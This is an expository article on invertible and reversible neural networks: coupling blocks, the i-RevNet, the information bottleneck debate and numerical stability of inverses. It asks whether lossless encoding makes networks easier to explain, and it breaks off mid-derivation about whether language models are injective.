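# Invertible and reversible neural networks, and whether lossless encoding makes them transparent

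## What a reversible network is and why it was hoped to be easier to explain

A reversible neural network is one whose layers are designed to have an explicit inverse, so a computer can calculate a layer's input from its output. Most neural networks lack this property. In any neural network, each layer takes a vector of numbers, applies a function with adjustable parameters and passes a new vector to the next layer. Training adjusts the parameters until the last vector is useful, for example as scores for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The vector a layer computes for an input is called the input's hidden code at that layer. A hidden code can contain many thousands of numbers, none of them labelled with a meaning, and this is a large part of why people struggle to explain how a network reached a decision.

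Engineers have built reversible networks since at least 2014, mainly to generate images, save memory during training and infer the causes of measurements. Some have also hoped that these networks would be easier to explain. If the hidden code still contains everything in the input, a person might be able to trace a decision from the code back to the picture.

### Layers that lose information

A map is injective, or lossless, if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, so the output identifies the input. It is invertible, or bijective, if it also reaches every point of its output space. The map that turns a number x into the pair (x, 0) is injective but not invertible, because (2, 0) can only have come from 2, but no number produces (2, 7). The difference matters when someone alters a hidden code and wants to see the corresponding input, which is guaranteed to exist only if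 the map is invertible. Reversibility also requires a workable procedure for recovering the input from the output, and an injective map may have no known one.

Ordinary layers are usually not injective, meaning that different inputs can produce the same output. The ReLU, which is very common in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −7 both become 0. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, so the patches (1, 2, 3, 9) and (4, 0, 8, 9) both become 9. Layers that output fewer numbers than they take in also lose information. For example, a layer that adds two numbers gives 8 for both (3, 5) and (4, 4). *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network* (Huang and Huang, 2025) states that a matrix that turns n numbers into fewer than n has no left inverse, meaning no second matrix can restore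 every input.

A ReLU layer can keep all the information in x if it computes both x and −x before applying the ReLU, because whichever of the two is positive survives. But ordinary training does not favour this arrangement, and *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) says deep networks typically learn a non-injective projection of the input.

### The coupling block

*NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014), a model for generating images, introduced the standard way to build a layer that loses no information. Its coupling block splits the input into two parts, leaves the first unchanged, and adds a function t of the first part to the second.

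Take the input (3, 5) and let t(x) = x². The first number stays 3. The second becomes 5 + 9 = 14, so the output is (3, 14). To go back, read off the 3, square it again, and subtract: 14 − 9 = 5. The input was (3, 5). In general the block and its inverse are

$$y_1 = x_1,\quad y_2 = x_2 + t(x_1) \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad x_1 = y_1,\quad x_2 = y_2 - t(y_1).$$

The block is invertible even though squaring is not (3 and −3 both give 9), because the inverse only has to compute t again on the first coordinate, which the block leaves unchanged, and subtract the result from the second. The input (−3, 5) becomes (−3, 14), which differs from (3, 14) in the first coordinate. So t can be any function of the right size, and in practice it is an ordinary neural network with ReLUs. Each block therefore contains a conventional, opaque network, which is easy to overlook when people describe reversible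 networks as a different kind of object. The lossless part is the structure around that network.

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, added a multiplication, which gives the affine coupling block:

$$y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1), \qquad x_2 = (y_2 - t(y_1)) \odot \exp(-s(y_1)).$$

Here s is a second unrestricted network and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If exp(s(3)) equals 2, the forward pass in the example gives 5 × 2 + 9 = 19, and the inverse gives (19 − 9) / 2 = 5. The exponential is never zero, so the division always works.

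A single block leaves half the input unchanged, so designers swap the two halves from one block to the next. In *NICE*, Dinh and colleagues found that at least three blocks are needed for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four.

### Families of reversible and invertible network

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, turned the coupling block to a quite different end. The usual training method, backpropagation, works from the last layer to the first and needs every layer's activations on the way, so a program must normally store them all, and memory use grows with depth. In their network, the RevNet, each half of the code updates the other:

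$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1).$$

The program undoes this in the opposite order, first x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). It can therefore discard activations and recompute them when needed. This takes about a third more arithmetic in theory and nearer a half more on graphics processors. However, a RevNet is not invertible from end to end, because a few of its layers shrink the image by skipping positions, which discards information. The program has to store the inputs to those layers instead of recomputing them.

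The i-RevNet (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) avoids the steps at which a RevNet loses information. Instead of skipping positions, it moves each two-by-two square of values into four separate channels, which halves the height and width, quadruples the number of channels and keeps every number. The bijective version carries 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers through every layer up to the last, as many as the input photograph has. A wider version pads the early code with channels of zeros, so it is injective but not bijective. Both versions lose information only at the end, when they average the final code over the image, apply a ReLU and project the result onto 1,000 class scores. Classification accuracy stayed close to that of conventional networks.

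In *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018), Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues built an invertible network without the split. A standard residual network (ResNet) consists of blocks that compute y = x + g(x), which can map different inputs to the same output. If g(x) = −x, for example, every output is zero. They proved that this cannot happen if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, which means that g shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed proportion and so can never cancel the whole difference between two inputs. Their network, the i-ResNet, has no formula for its inverse, but a simple iteration finds it. The iteration starts with y as a guess for x and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − g(guess). For g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.06 and so on, approaching the true input, 2. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks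 Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) found that 10 to 20 iterations were enough for small errors in most cases.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network with a particular training objective. It maps data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and in return gives an exact probability density for each data point. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, review the theory, which rests on the change-of-variables formula. If f takes a data point x to its code, then

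$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\;\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first factor is the density of the code under the simple distribution. The second is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of f. It measures how much f stretches or squeezes a small volume around x. For example, if f doubles every number, data between 0 and 1 become codes between 0 and 2. If the codes have a uniform density of ½, the formula gives the data a density of ½ × 2 = 1. Without the factor of 2, the total probability of the data would be ½ instead of 1.

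The determinant also matters during training, which raises the density of the observed data. Without this factor, the network could achieve a high density just by squeezing every input towards the peak of the Gaussian. The determinant takes a lot of computation for a general network but very little for coupling blocks. It is exactly 1 for additive blocks, and the exponential of the sum of the entries of s(x₁) for affine blocks. Once f is trained, a user can run it forwards to evaluate the density of a given image, or draw a random code from the Gaussian and run f backwards to produce a new image.

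Papers use the names differently. *VINA* (2026), for example, reserves "invertible neural network" for models trained partly on observed outputs and calls the rest normalizing flows.

All of these families are used for practical reasons. In *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) built language models in which each hidden state equals an earlier state plus an update computed from the state in between, so the earlier state can be recovered by subtraction. They report memory savings of an order of magnitude and a way to convert existing models with a little extra training. In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) used the same construction to train a language model of 118.67 billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and presents reversibility only as a way to make the training run fit on the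 machine and finish. Flows are attractive for image generation because they can be trained on exact likelihoods. In *STARFlow*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled a text-to-image flow at Apple to 3.8 billion parameters, with image quality approaching that of the best diffusion models, the dominant rival method. Another image generator, *FARMER* (2025), combines a flow over pixels with an autoregressive transformer. Scientists also use invertible networks for inverse problems, where they have a measurement and want the range of causes that could have produced it.

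### Measuring what survives

Mutual information puts a number on what a layer preserves. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X | Y) is what remains once Y is known. Imagine an input that is one of four equally likely photographs, two of cats and two of dogs. Picking out one of four takes 2 bits. A layer that gives each photograph its own code has 2 bits of mutual information with the input. A layer that gives both cats one code and both dogs another has 1 bit, and the missing bit is which cat or which dog it was.

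By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so further computation cannot restore lost information. In a plain chain, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the input can never increase from one layer to the next. An injective layer preserves this information because its output determines its input.

In *Training Invertible Neural Networks as Autoencoders* (2023, first presented in 2019), Nguyen, Ardizzone and Köthe compared conventional and invertible autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image into a short code and rebuild it. On handwritten digits, the conventional autoencoders stopped improving once the code had about 12 numbers, and one with two extra layers did worse than the shallower ones. The invertible autoencoders kept improving as the code grew. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that conventional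 networks lose information with every added layer, while invertible ones have no such intrinsic loss. The results fit this hypothesis but do not settle it. The experiments measured reconstruction error, and a deeper network can also reconstruct badly because it is harder to train.

Mutual information can be high no matter how much effort it takes to use the information. *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (2020), which defends invertible networks for cleaning up noisy images, illustrates this with a network that maps the noise to values extremely close to zero. All the information about the noise is still present, but nobody looking at the picture can see it.

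### What would count as transparent

"Transparent" has several meanings, and arguments about invertible networks tend to switch between them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates three. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and intermediate calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree is labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for deep networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats these as nested levels, so that a simulatable model also has the other two properties.

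Later authors have used "algorithmic transparency" more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to any model whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Every network with published weights meets that definition, invertible or not, so Lipton's is more useful here.

Lipton contrasts all of this with post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information about a decision without showing how the model works. Examples are a heat map of the pixels that affected a score and a similar past case shown beside a diagnosis.

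Invertibility does not obviously provide any of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. The bijective i-RevNet has 300 layers, too many for a person to step through by hand in either direction. The networks inside its coupling blocks are as hard to decompose as any others, and it is trained in the usual way. An inverse can turn any hidden code into a picture, but this looks more like a tool for post-hoc explanation.

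### The hope as an argument

Writers who expect invertible networks to be easier to explain rarely set out the reasoning in full. It seems to run as follows.

1. To explain a network's decision, a person has to trace the hidden codes behind it back to the input.
2. Where a layer has sent several inputs to the same code, the person cannot complete the trace, because the code no longer determines the input.
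3. An invertible network sends no two inputs to the same code, at least before its final projection onto the classes.
4. So an invertible network is easier to explain than a conventional one.

Researchers made this claim early, but with varying strength. In 2016 Dinh and colleagues listed "an interpretable latent space" among the attractions of Real NVP. Two years later, Jacobsen and colleagues were much more careful. They concluded that understanding how changes in a hidden code relate to the input is an important step towards interpretable networks, and that with an invertible network "one could potentially back-track a property" from one to the other. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues went further in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019), writing that accurate reconstruction gives such networks "the potential to unravel the black-box model", but they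 also proposed a method and tried it on simulated data and handwritten digits.

More recent claims are looser. Huang and Huang write that exact, near-lossless transformation "enhances their robustness and interpretability", in a paper with experiments on hiding, rescaling and decolorizing images. *Unsupervised Multi-modal Medical Image Registration via Invertible Translation* (2026) says the reversible architecture allows precise manipulation of latent spaces, but such control needs more than an inverse. According to the same passage, invertible networks suffer "slight information loss".

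The third premise is the safest because it holds by construction in exact arithmetic, though computers round numbers. The second is weaker than it looks. If two inputs share a code, every later layer treats them identically, so their differences play no further part in the decision. A person explaining that decision may want to know the full set of inputs that share the code, and a conventional network has such a set just as an invertible one does. The person also usually has the original input already, so recovering it explains nothing by itself. It is more interesting to apply the inverse to codes that someone has deliberately changed.

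The conclusion that invertible networks are easier to explain also assumes that lost information is a main reason why networks are hard to explain. It might be a minor reason compared with the size of the computation and the lack of labels on its parts, and invertible networks share both of those problems. An older objection is that networks classify well because they discard irrelevant information. Many researchers believed this, and if they were right, a network that keeps everything up to its last layer would be a poor classifier and hardly worth explaining.

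## Whether a good classifier must discard information

Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, while an uncompressed photograph of the size these networks use takes about 1.2 million. A classifier therefore has to discard almost everything about its input by the time it outputs a label. Researchers disagreed about where this has to happen, but the common belief was that the hidden layers must do it step by step. Jacobsen and colleagues built the i-RevNet to test that belief.

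### The information bottleneck account

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, gave this belief a mathematical form. Write X for the input, Y for the correct label and T for the hidden code. They proposed that a good layer makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the information the code keeps about the input, the second is the information it keeps about the label, and β sets how much weight the second gets. For the four photographs of two cats and two dogs, the ideal layer gives both cats one code and both dogs another. This keeps the one bit that decides the label and drops the bit about which cat or dog it was.

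Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that such compression helps a network generalize, or perform well on data it was not trained on. In their argument, if a layer uses K distinct codes and there are n training examples, the possible error in an estimate of the label information grows in proportion to K/√n. With 1,000 training photographs and ten codes, around 100 examples show which label goes with each code. If every photograph has its own code, a new photograph gets a code that never occurred in training, so counting past cases can't help predict its label. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

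Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this compression in small networks during training. Each input was 12 binary digits, so only 4,096 inputs were possible. The neurons used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into. Across 50 random starts, the layers gained information about the label for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands of passes. The researchers attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a random sample of the data at each step, and believed this loss was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

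In the same experiments, the first hidden layer had 12 neurons for 12 inputs and lost no information. The researchers remarked that such one-to-one transformations "do not help learning". An invertible network is a chain of such transformations up to its final projection.

### Whether the compression is real

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The compression phase disappeared, but the networks still generalized well. They traced the difference to the bins used to estimate mutual information. If a neuron computes tanh(wx) with w = 1, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins. Weights tend to grow during training, and with w = 5 both outputs exceed 0.9999 and fall into the top bin. The estimated information drops, even though the two outputs still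 differ and tanh is one-to-one. The network itself has no bins, and without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and the code is generally infinite, so it cannot fall as it appears to in the plots.

Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalization do not always occur together. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. Linear networks did not compress, and some generalized well while others did badly. Compression also appeared when they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it.

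One of their experiments supports part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. Total information about the input did not fall during training, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. To get finite numbers, they had to assume some noise in the code, so the result means that the network made the irrelevant inputs weak relative to that assumed noise, not necessarily that it erased them.

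*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews this literature and concludes that most reported compression is compatible with a geometric effect, in which codes move closer together and so more of them share a bin. Different estimators measure different things even when their plots have the same axis labels. On a finite dataset, most networks give every image its own code, so the true mutual information stays at the logarithm of the number of images throughout training. Geiger also noted that in networks with state-of-the-art accuracy, wide and convolutional layers often behave almost invertibly on the test images. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one.

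*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. Even then, 10,000 test images gave reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten neurons. In a large majority of experiments, the networks compressed, with information about the input ending at least 25% below its peak. But the rank correlation between retained information and accuracy differed in sign between cases. It was −0.76 for one architecture on handwritten digits and +0.86 for another on pictures of clothing. Compression can come from discarding irrelevant detail or, in an underfitted network, from discarding information needed for correct classification.

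Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the bottleneck account to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They followed a model with 7 billion parameters through training and again found expansion followed by slow compression. Across six model families, models closer to the theoretical optimum did better on benchmarks. The study's estimator, a softened form of binning, scales every code to the same length and records which of a set of random directions it points towards. This measures how codes are arranged, so a model could produce the same pattern without giving any two inputs the same code.

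### The i-RevNet experiment

These disputes depend on how one measures information inside a network. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided having to measure it by building a network whose hidden layers cannot lose information and testing whether it could still classify photographs.

The main obstacle was downsampling. Ordinary networks shrink the image by pooling or skipping positions, which saves computation and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in the image. The i-RevNet moves values into extra channels instead. In the bijective version, five such steps turn 3 channels of 224 × 224 into 3,072 channels of 7 × 7.

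The 2018 results on ImageNet were as follows. Top-1 error is the share of test photographs for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Network | Hidden layers lossless? | Top-1 error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

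The injective version matched the ResNet's error rate, but with about seven times as many parameters. The bijective version was roughly the same size as the conventional networks, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points higher than the RevNet's and 2 points higher than the ResNet's. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed this to its narrower early layers and thought that more tuning would reduce the gap. Training an i-RevNet also took about a third longer than training a RevNet. So losslessness had modest drawbacks in these experiments, but the networks still classified far better than one would expect if hidden layers had to discard information.

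They then examined how the bijective network separates the classes. Using 100 of the ImageNet classes, they averaged the code at each depth over the image and trained a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the result. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new image the label of the training image with the closest code. Both classifiers became more accurate with depth, much as they did on a ResNet, with a sharp rise over the last three layers. Some of the improvement may be due to the averaging, which leaves one number per channel. The number of channels grows with depth, so the classifiers had 12 numbers per image near the input and 3,072 at the end.

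The part of the final code that matters for classification is also small. Jacobsen and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the codes vary most, and kept only those. Accuracy on the 100 classes fell noticeably only when they kept fewer than about 200 directions.

### What the experiment refutes

The i-RevNet shows that a network's hidden layers need not lose information for it to generalize on a hard task. It also contradicts the remark that one-to-one layers do not help learning. The bijective version has 100 three-layer blocks, each one-to-one as a whole, and a simple classifier does far better on the output of the last block than on the output of the first.

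The counting argument does not apply because it treats codes as unrelated labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had acknowledged the underlying weakness that mutual information stays the same if someone shuffles the inputs at random, so it does not depend on which inputs resemble each other. A classifier does use resemblance. For example, a new photograph of a cat gets a code that no training photograph had, but if training has moved the codes of cats close together, the new code is near them and gets the right label.

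An invertible network can move images of the same class closer together without merging them, which Jacobsen and colleagues call contraction. Suppose two photographs of cats start at a distance of 10 and end at a distance of 0.01. Their codes still differ, so an exact inverse can recover both photographs, but a small error in the code could turn one into the other. A binned estimate of information would probably show compression, because the two codes would likely fall in the same bin. This may be why the two sides describe similar behaviour in such different terms.

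However, the decision still discards almost everything. In the bijective i-RevNet, the final averaging reduces the code from 150,528 numbers to 3,072, and the projection onto class scores reduces it further. Many different photographs can therefore produce the same scores, just as in a conventional network. The i-RevNet loses information only after the final code, so anyone studying what the decision ignores can still find it there. But the result with 200 directions suggests that the network uses rather little of what it keeps.

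The comparison with the ResNet matters most for transparency. The class becomes easier to read with depth in both networks, so losslessness cannot be the reason. The more likely reason is that training to classify rearranges the codes in both. Reading the class from a hidden layer also gives only limited transparency, because the network outputs the class anyway. If a linear classifier succeeds at some layer, it shows that the class is readable there, but not which features of the animal led to it.

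Mutual information also cannot distinguish a code whose entries each have a clear meaning from an invertibly scrambled version of it, because the scrambling leaves both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the related observation that a huge number of differently weighted networks perform almost equally well, and concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless". This seems too strong, since a neuron could have a clear role in one network even if neurons in other networks have different roles.

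### What ordinary image networks lose

The i-RevNet shows that hidden layers can keep everything, but not how much ordinary ones lose. In October 2026, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this in nine networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of its input, so they asked how well a decoder could reconstruct a patch from the layer's output at that position. Their main decoder was linear, and they scored it on images it had not seen:

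$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Here X is the patch, X̂ is the reconstruction and MSE is the mean squared error. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average patch. The patch comes from the layer's input, not from the original photograph, so the score measures only the information lost in that layer.

In seven of the nine networks, the scores of layers whose filters cover more than one position fell from about 1.0 in the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. The score fell less in MobileNetV2, to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it recovered to 0.79 in the last layer. But depth does not reliably predict the score, since the layers in ResNet50 that expand the number of channels scored close to 1.0 at every depth.

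Spiridonov and colleagues found a more consistent predictor, which they call effective compression. It is the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of values the layer outputs per position. Layers with a ratio below 1 have room for nearly all the variation that reaches them, and they scored close to 1 at any depth. Four layers of ResNet50 show why this works better than comparing nominal sizes. All four turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128, yet they scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 respectively, so the layer that lost the least information had the input that varied in the fewest directions.

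To separate the effects of training and architecture, the researchers replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and fed it the same patches. They made 13 comparisons, including four with networks trained on smaller image collections. Recovery was slightly worse from trained layers than from random ones in ten of these, but the average differences ranged only from −0.10 to +0.04. A trained layer therefore loses about as much as a random layer of the same shape, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that layers mainly learn what to discard. The small averages conceal opposing effects. When the researchers gave random layers the directions to which the trained weights respond, recovery improved in 11 of the 13 networks. When they copied the relative strengths of those directions, or how often each neuron is active, recovery worsened in all 13.

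A high score does not mean the original picture has survived. In the last layer of the VGG16 network, the score was 0.98 after training on ten classes and 0.75 after training on a hundred. The average gap was almost the same with random weights, so the gap comes from the layers' inputs. The ten-class network had probably already reduced its late codes to a few directions, which are easy to reconstruct.

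A low score does not prove that the information is gone, because a linear decoder can fail to rebuild a patch even when no two patches share a code. In layers that narrow the code, larger decoders recovered more, so the scores are lower bounds on what can be recovered. Recovery can also rank two layers in the opposite order from mutual information, because it gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most.

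## How lossless a network is in theory and in finite precision

A reversible network loses no information in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can destroy information. Recovering an input from its code has three separate requirements. No two inputs can share a code, the inverse must be practical to compute, and the inverse must be stable, meaning that it does not greatly magnify small errors in the code.

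Encryption shows that a lossless code can be entirely unreadable. Every message has its own ciphertext, but nobody can feasibly recover the message without the key. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the blocks of the i-RevNet resemble Feistel ciphers, which also use one half of the data to alter the other. Anyone who has the network's weights effectively has the key, so they can still run the network backwards.

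An inverse can also be easy to compute but unstable. Dividing a number by a trillion gives a different result for every input, and multiplying by a trillion undoes it. But an error of 0.001 in the stored result becomes an error of a billion in the recovered number.

### How rounding errors grow

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, analysed stability using the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. This is the smallest number L for which

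$$\|F^{-1}(y_1) - F^{-1}(y_2)\| \le L\,\|y_1 - y_2\|$$

holds for every pair of codes. If L is 10, codes that differ by 0.01 come from inputs that differ by at most 0.1. Now suppose that rounding in the forward pass puts an error δ into the code, and that rounding in the inverse adds a further error δ′ to the result. The reconstruction x̂ then satisfies

$$\|x - \hat x\| \le L\,\|\delta\| + \|\delta'\|.$$

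The inverse can multiply the forward error δ by as much as L, so a large L can ruin the reconstruction even when δ is tiny.

Their example is an affine coupling block that always multiplies the second coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. With the input (1, 1), the first coordinate stays at 1 and repeated blocks turn the second into 0.2235, 0.1458, 0.1380, then 0.1373. Each block brings it ten times closer to a limit of about 0.137174. After eight blocks it is less than 0.00000001 from the limit. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are about 0.000000015 apart, so the computer stores almost the same number whether the second coordinate started at 1 or at 0. In exact arithmetic, undoing the eight blocks returns 1. In single precision, the inverse multiplies the last rounding error by 10 eight times, so the recovered value can be wrong by 0.7 or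 more.

If the block only adds 0.123456789, the inverse does not amplify rounding errors. Each step introduces an error of less than one ten-millionth, so after eight blocks the reconstruction is still accurate to about one part in a million.

Behrmann and colleagues call the affine block's failure an exploding inverse, and prove that the two kinds of block differ in this way in general. For an additive block, one finite L holds for all inputs if the network inside the block has a finite Lipschitz constant. No finite L holds for all inputs to an affine block, because changing the first half of the input alters the scale, and the effect is proportional to the second half, which can be arbitrarily large.

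### Exploding inverses in trained networks

Training a normalizing flow gives some protection against an unstable inverse, but only near the training data. The training objective increases with the logarithm of the Jacobian determinant's absolute value. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, which are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. Very small factors make the inverse greatly amplify small errors, and training strongly penalizes them because the logarithm falls steeply near zero.

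To see what happens elsewhere, the researchers tested two flows trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Glow uses affine coupling blocks, and Residual Flow uses blocks with a limited Lipschitz constant, like those of the i-ResNet. They ran images forwards and then backwards through each flow and counted how often the reconstruction overflowed, meaning it produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

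| Images | Glow: share that overflowed | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: share that overflowed | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.035 |
| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | none left | 0% | 0.002 to 0.017 |

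Residual Flow never overflowed, but on CIFAR-10 its error was more than 400 times as large as Glow's, probably because it computes its inverse iteratively and stops after a limited number of steps. A stable inverse therefore protects against overflow but is not necessarily more accurate on images like those in the training data.

A flow can reconstruct even images like its training data badly. Flows train on photographs with a little random noise added to each pixel. Behrmann and colleagues searched the possible noisy versions of a training image and found some that the flow reconstructed badly. When they ran an affine flow trained on photographs of faces backwards from random codes, it also produced samples with undefined pixel values.

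This matters for explanation because deliberately changed codes may not resemble those of training images, and Glow failed most often away from its training data.

Classifiers have less protection than flows, since their usual training objective does not discourage tiny singular values. Classification may even encourage them, because it moves images of the same class closer together. If a network shrinks a distance a thousandfold, its inverse must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,000. In the same study, two classifiers reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only one remained invertible in practice. The additive classifier reached 89.7%, with a mean reconstruction error of 0.043. The affine classifier reached 89.1%, but its reconstructions overflowed. Its smallest singular value was about 2 × 10⁻¹², so its inverse could magnify an error some 500 billion times.

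Either of two changes to training fixed the affine classifier. The first penalizes the network when a small change in an input causes a large change in its code, or the reverse. This gave 89.5% accuracy and a reconstruction error of about 0.001, with about 26% more computation. The second adds the flow objective with a small weight, and it worked about as well.

Designers can also change the blocks. Keeping the scale between 0.5 and 1 stops it from approaching zero. This helped, but the inverse could still explode far from the data. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of every block, as in Residual Flow, gives stability everywhere but restricts the functions the network can represent. Additive blocks can be inverted exactly by using fixed-point numbers and storing any digits that would otherwise be lost. Addition and subtraction then cancel perfectly, however unstable the inverse is, but this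 requires extra memory.

### Why the i-RevNet still recovers its input

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues computed the singular values of the bijective i-RevNet, which uses additive blocks, around a typical ImageNet photograph. Of the 150,528 directions in which the photograph can change, the 1,000 with the largest singular values accounted for 80% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the top 10,000 accounted for 97%. Small changes to the photograph in the other 140,000 or so directions have relatively little effect on the code, so the inverse is ill-conditioned, meaning it has to magnify those effects to recover the changes.

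Yet the network reconstructed ImageNet photographs with an average relative error of about 3 in a million, and pure noise images with an error of about 5 in a million. The two findings are compatible because rounding a number in single precision changes it by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, so even a fiftyfold magnification produces an error of only 3 in a million. The energy figures also suggest that the instability is moderate. They imply that the typical singular value among the weak directions is about a twentieth of that among the top 10,000, although this average can hide some much smaller values.

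The explicit inverse also helps, because it computes the input directly from the code. Jacobsen and colleagues expected that searching for an input that fits the code would be very hard. But an explicit formula does not make the inverse less sensitive to edits. A 1% change to the code along a weak direction may change the resulting picture by far more than 1%. The near-perfect reconstructions show that the i-RevNet preserves its input, but they give little idea of how it will respond to altered codes.

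Conventional networks are not designed to be invertible, but they can still be injective over a limited set of inputs. In *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) calculated the size of such sets for small ReLU networks. In a random network with one input and two hidden layers of ten neurons, no two inputs within 0.322 of −1 gave the same output, although the network was not injective overall. Whether a network is lossless therefore depends on the inputs considered. Language models, for example, take only sequences from a finite vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors.

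### Ordinary language models are injective too

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden code for each token at every layer. In the standard design, the decoder-only transformer, each code depends only on its own token and the ones before it. So only the code at the last position can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

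*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts have different codes at the last position. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and real-analytic components, meaning that a power series describes each component exactly around every point. GELU and SiLU, the smooth activation functions used in most current language models, meet this condition, but ReLU does not. The initial parameters must be drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must use a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

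A model with a single parameter θ shows the idea of the proof. Suppose it gives two prompts the codes θ and θ². These coincide only if θ is 0 or 1, and a number drawn from a Gaussian has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. The argument can fail with ReLU, because codes such as max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ) are both zero whenever θ is negative, which is half of all draws.

For a real model, let r(s; θ) be the last-position code of prompt s when the parameters are θ, and consider the squared distance between the codes of two prompts:

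$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

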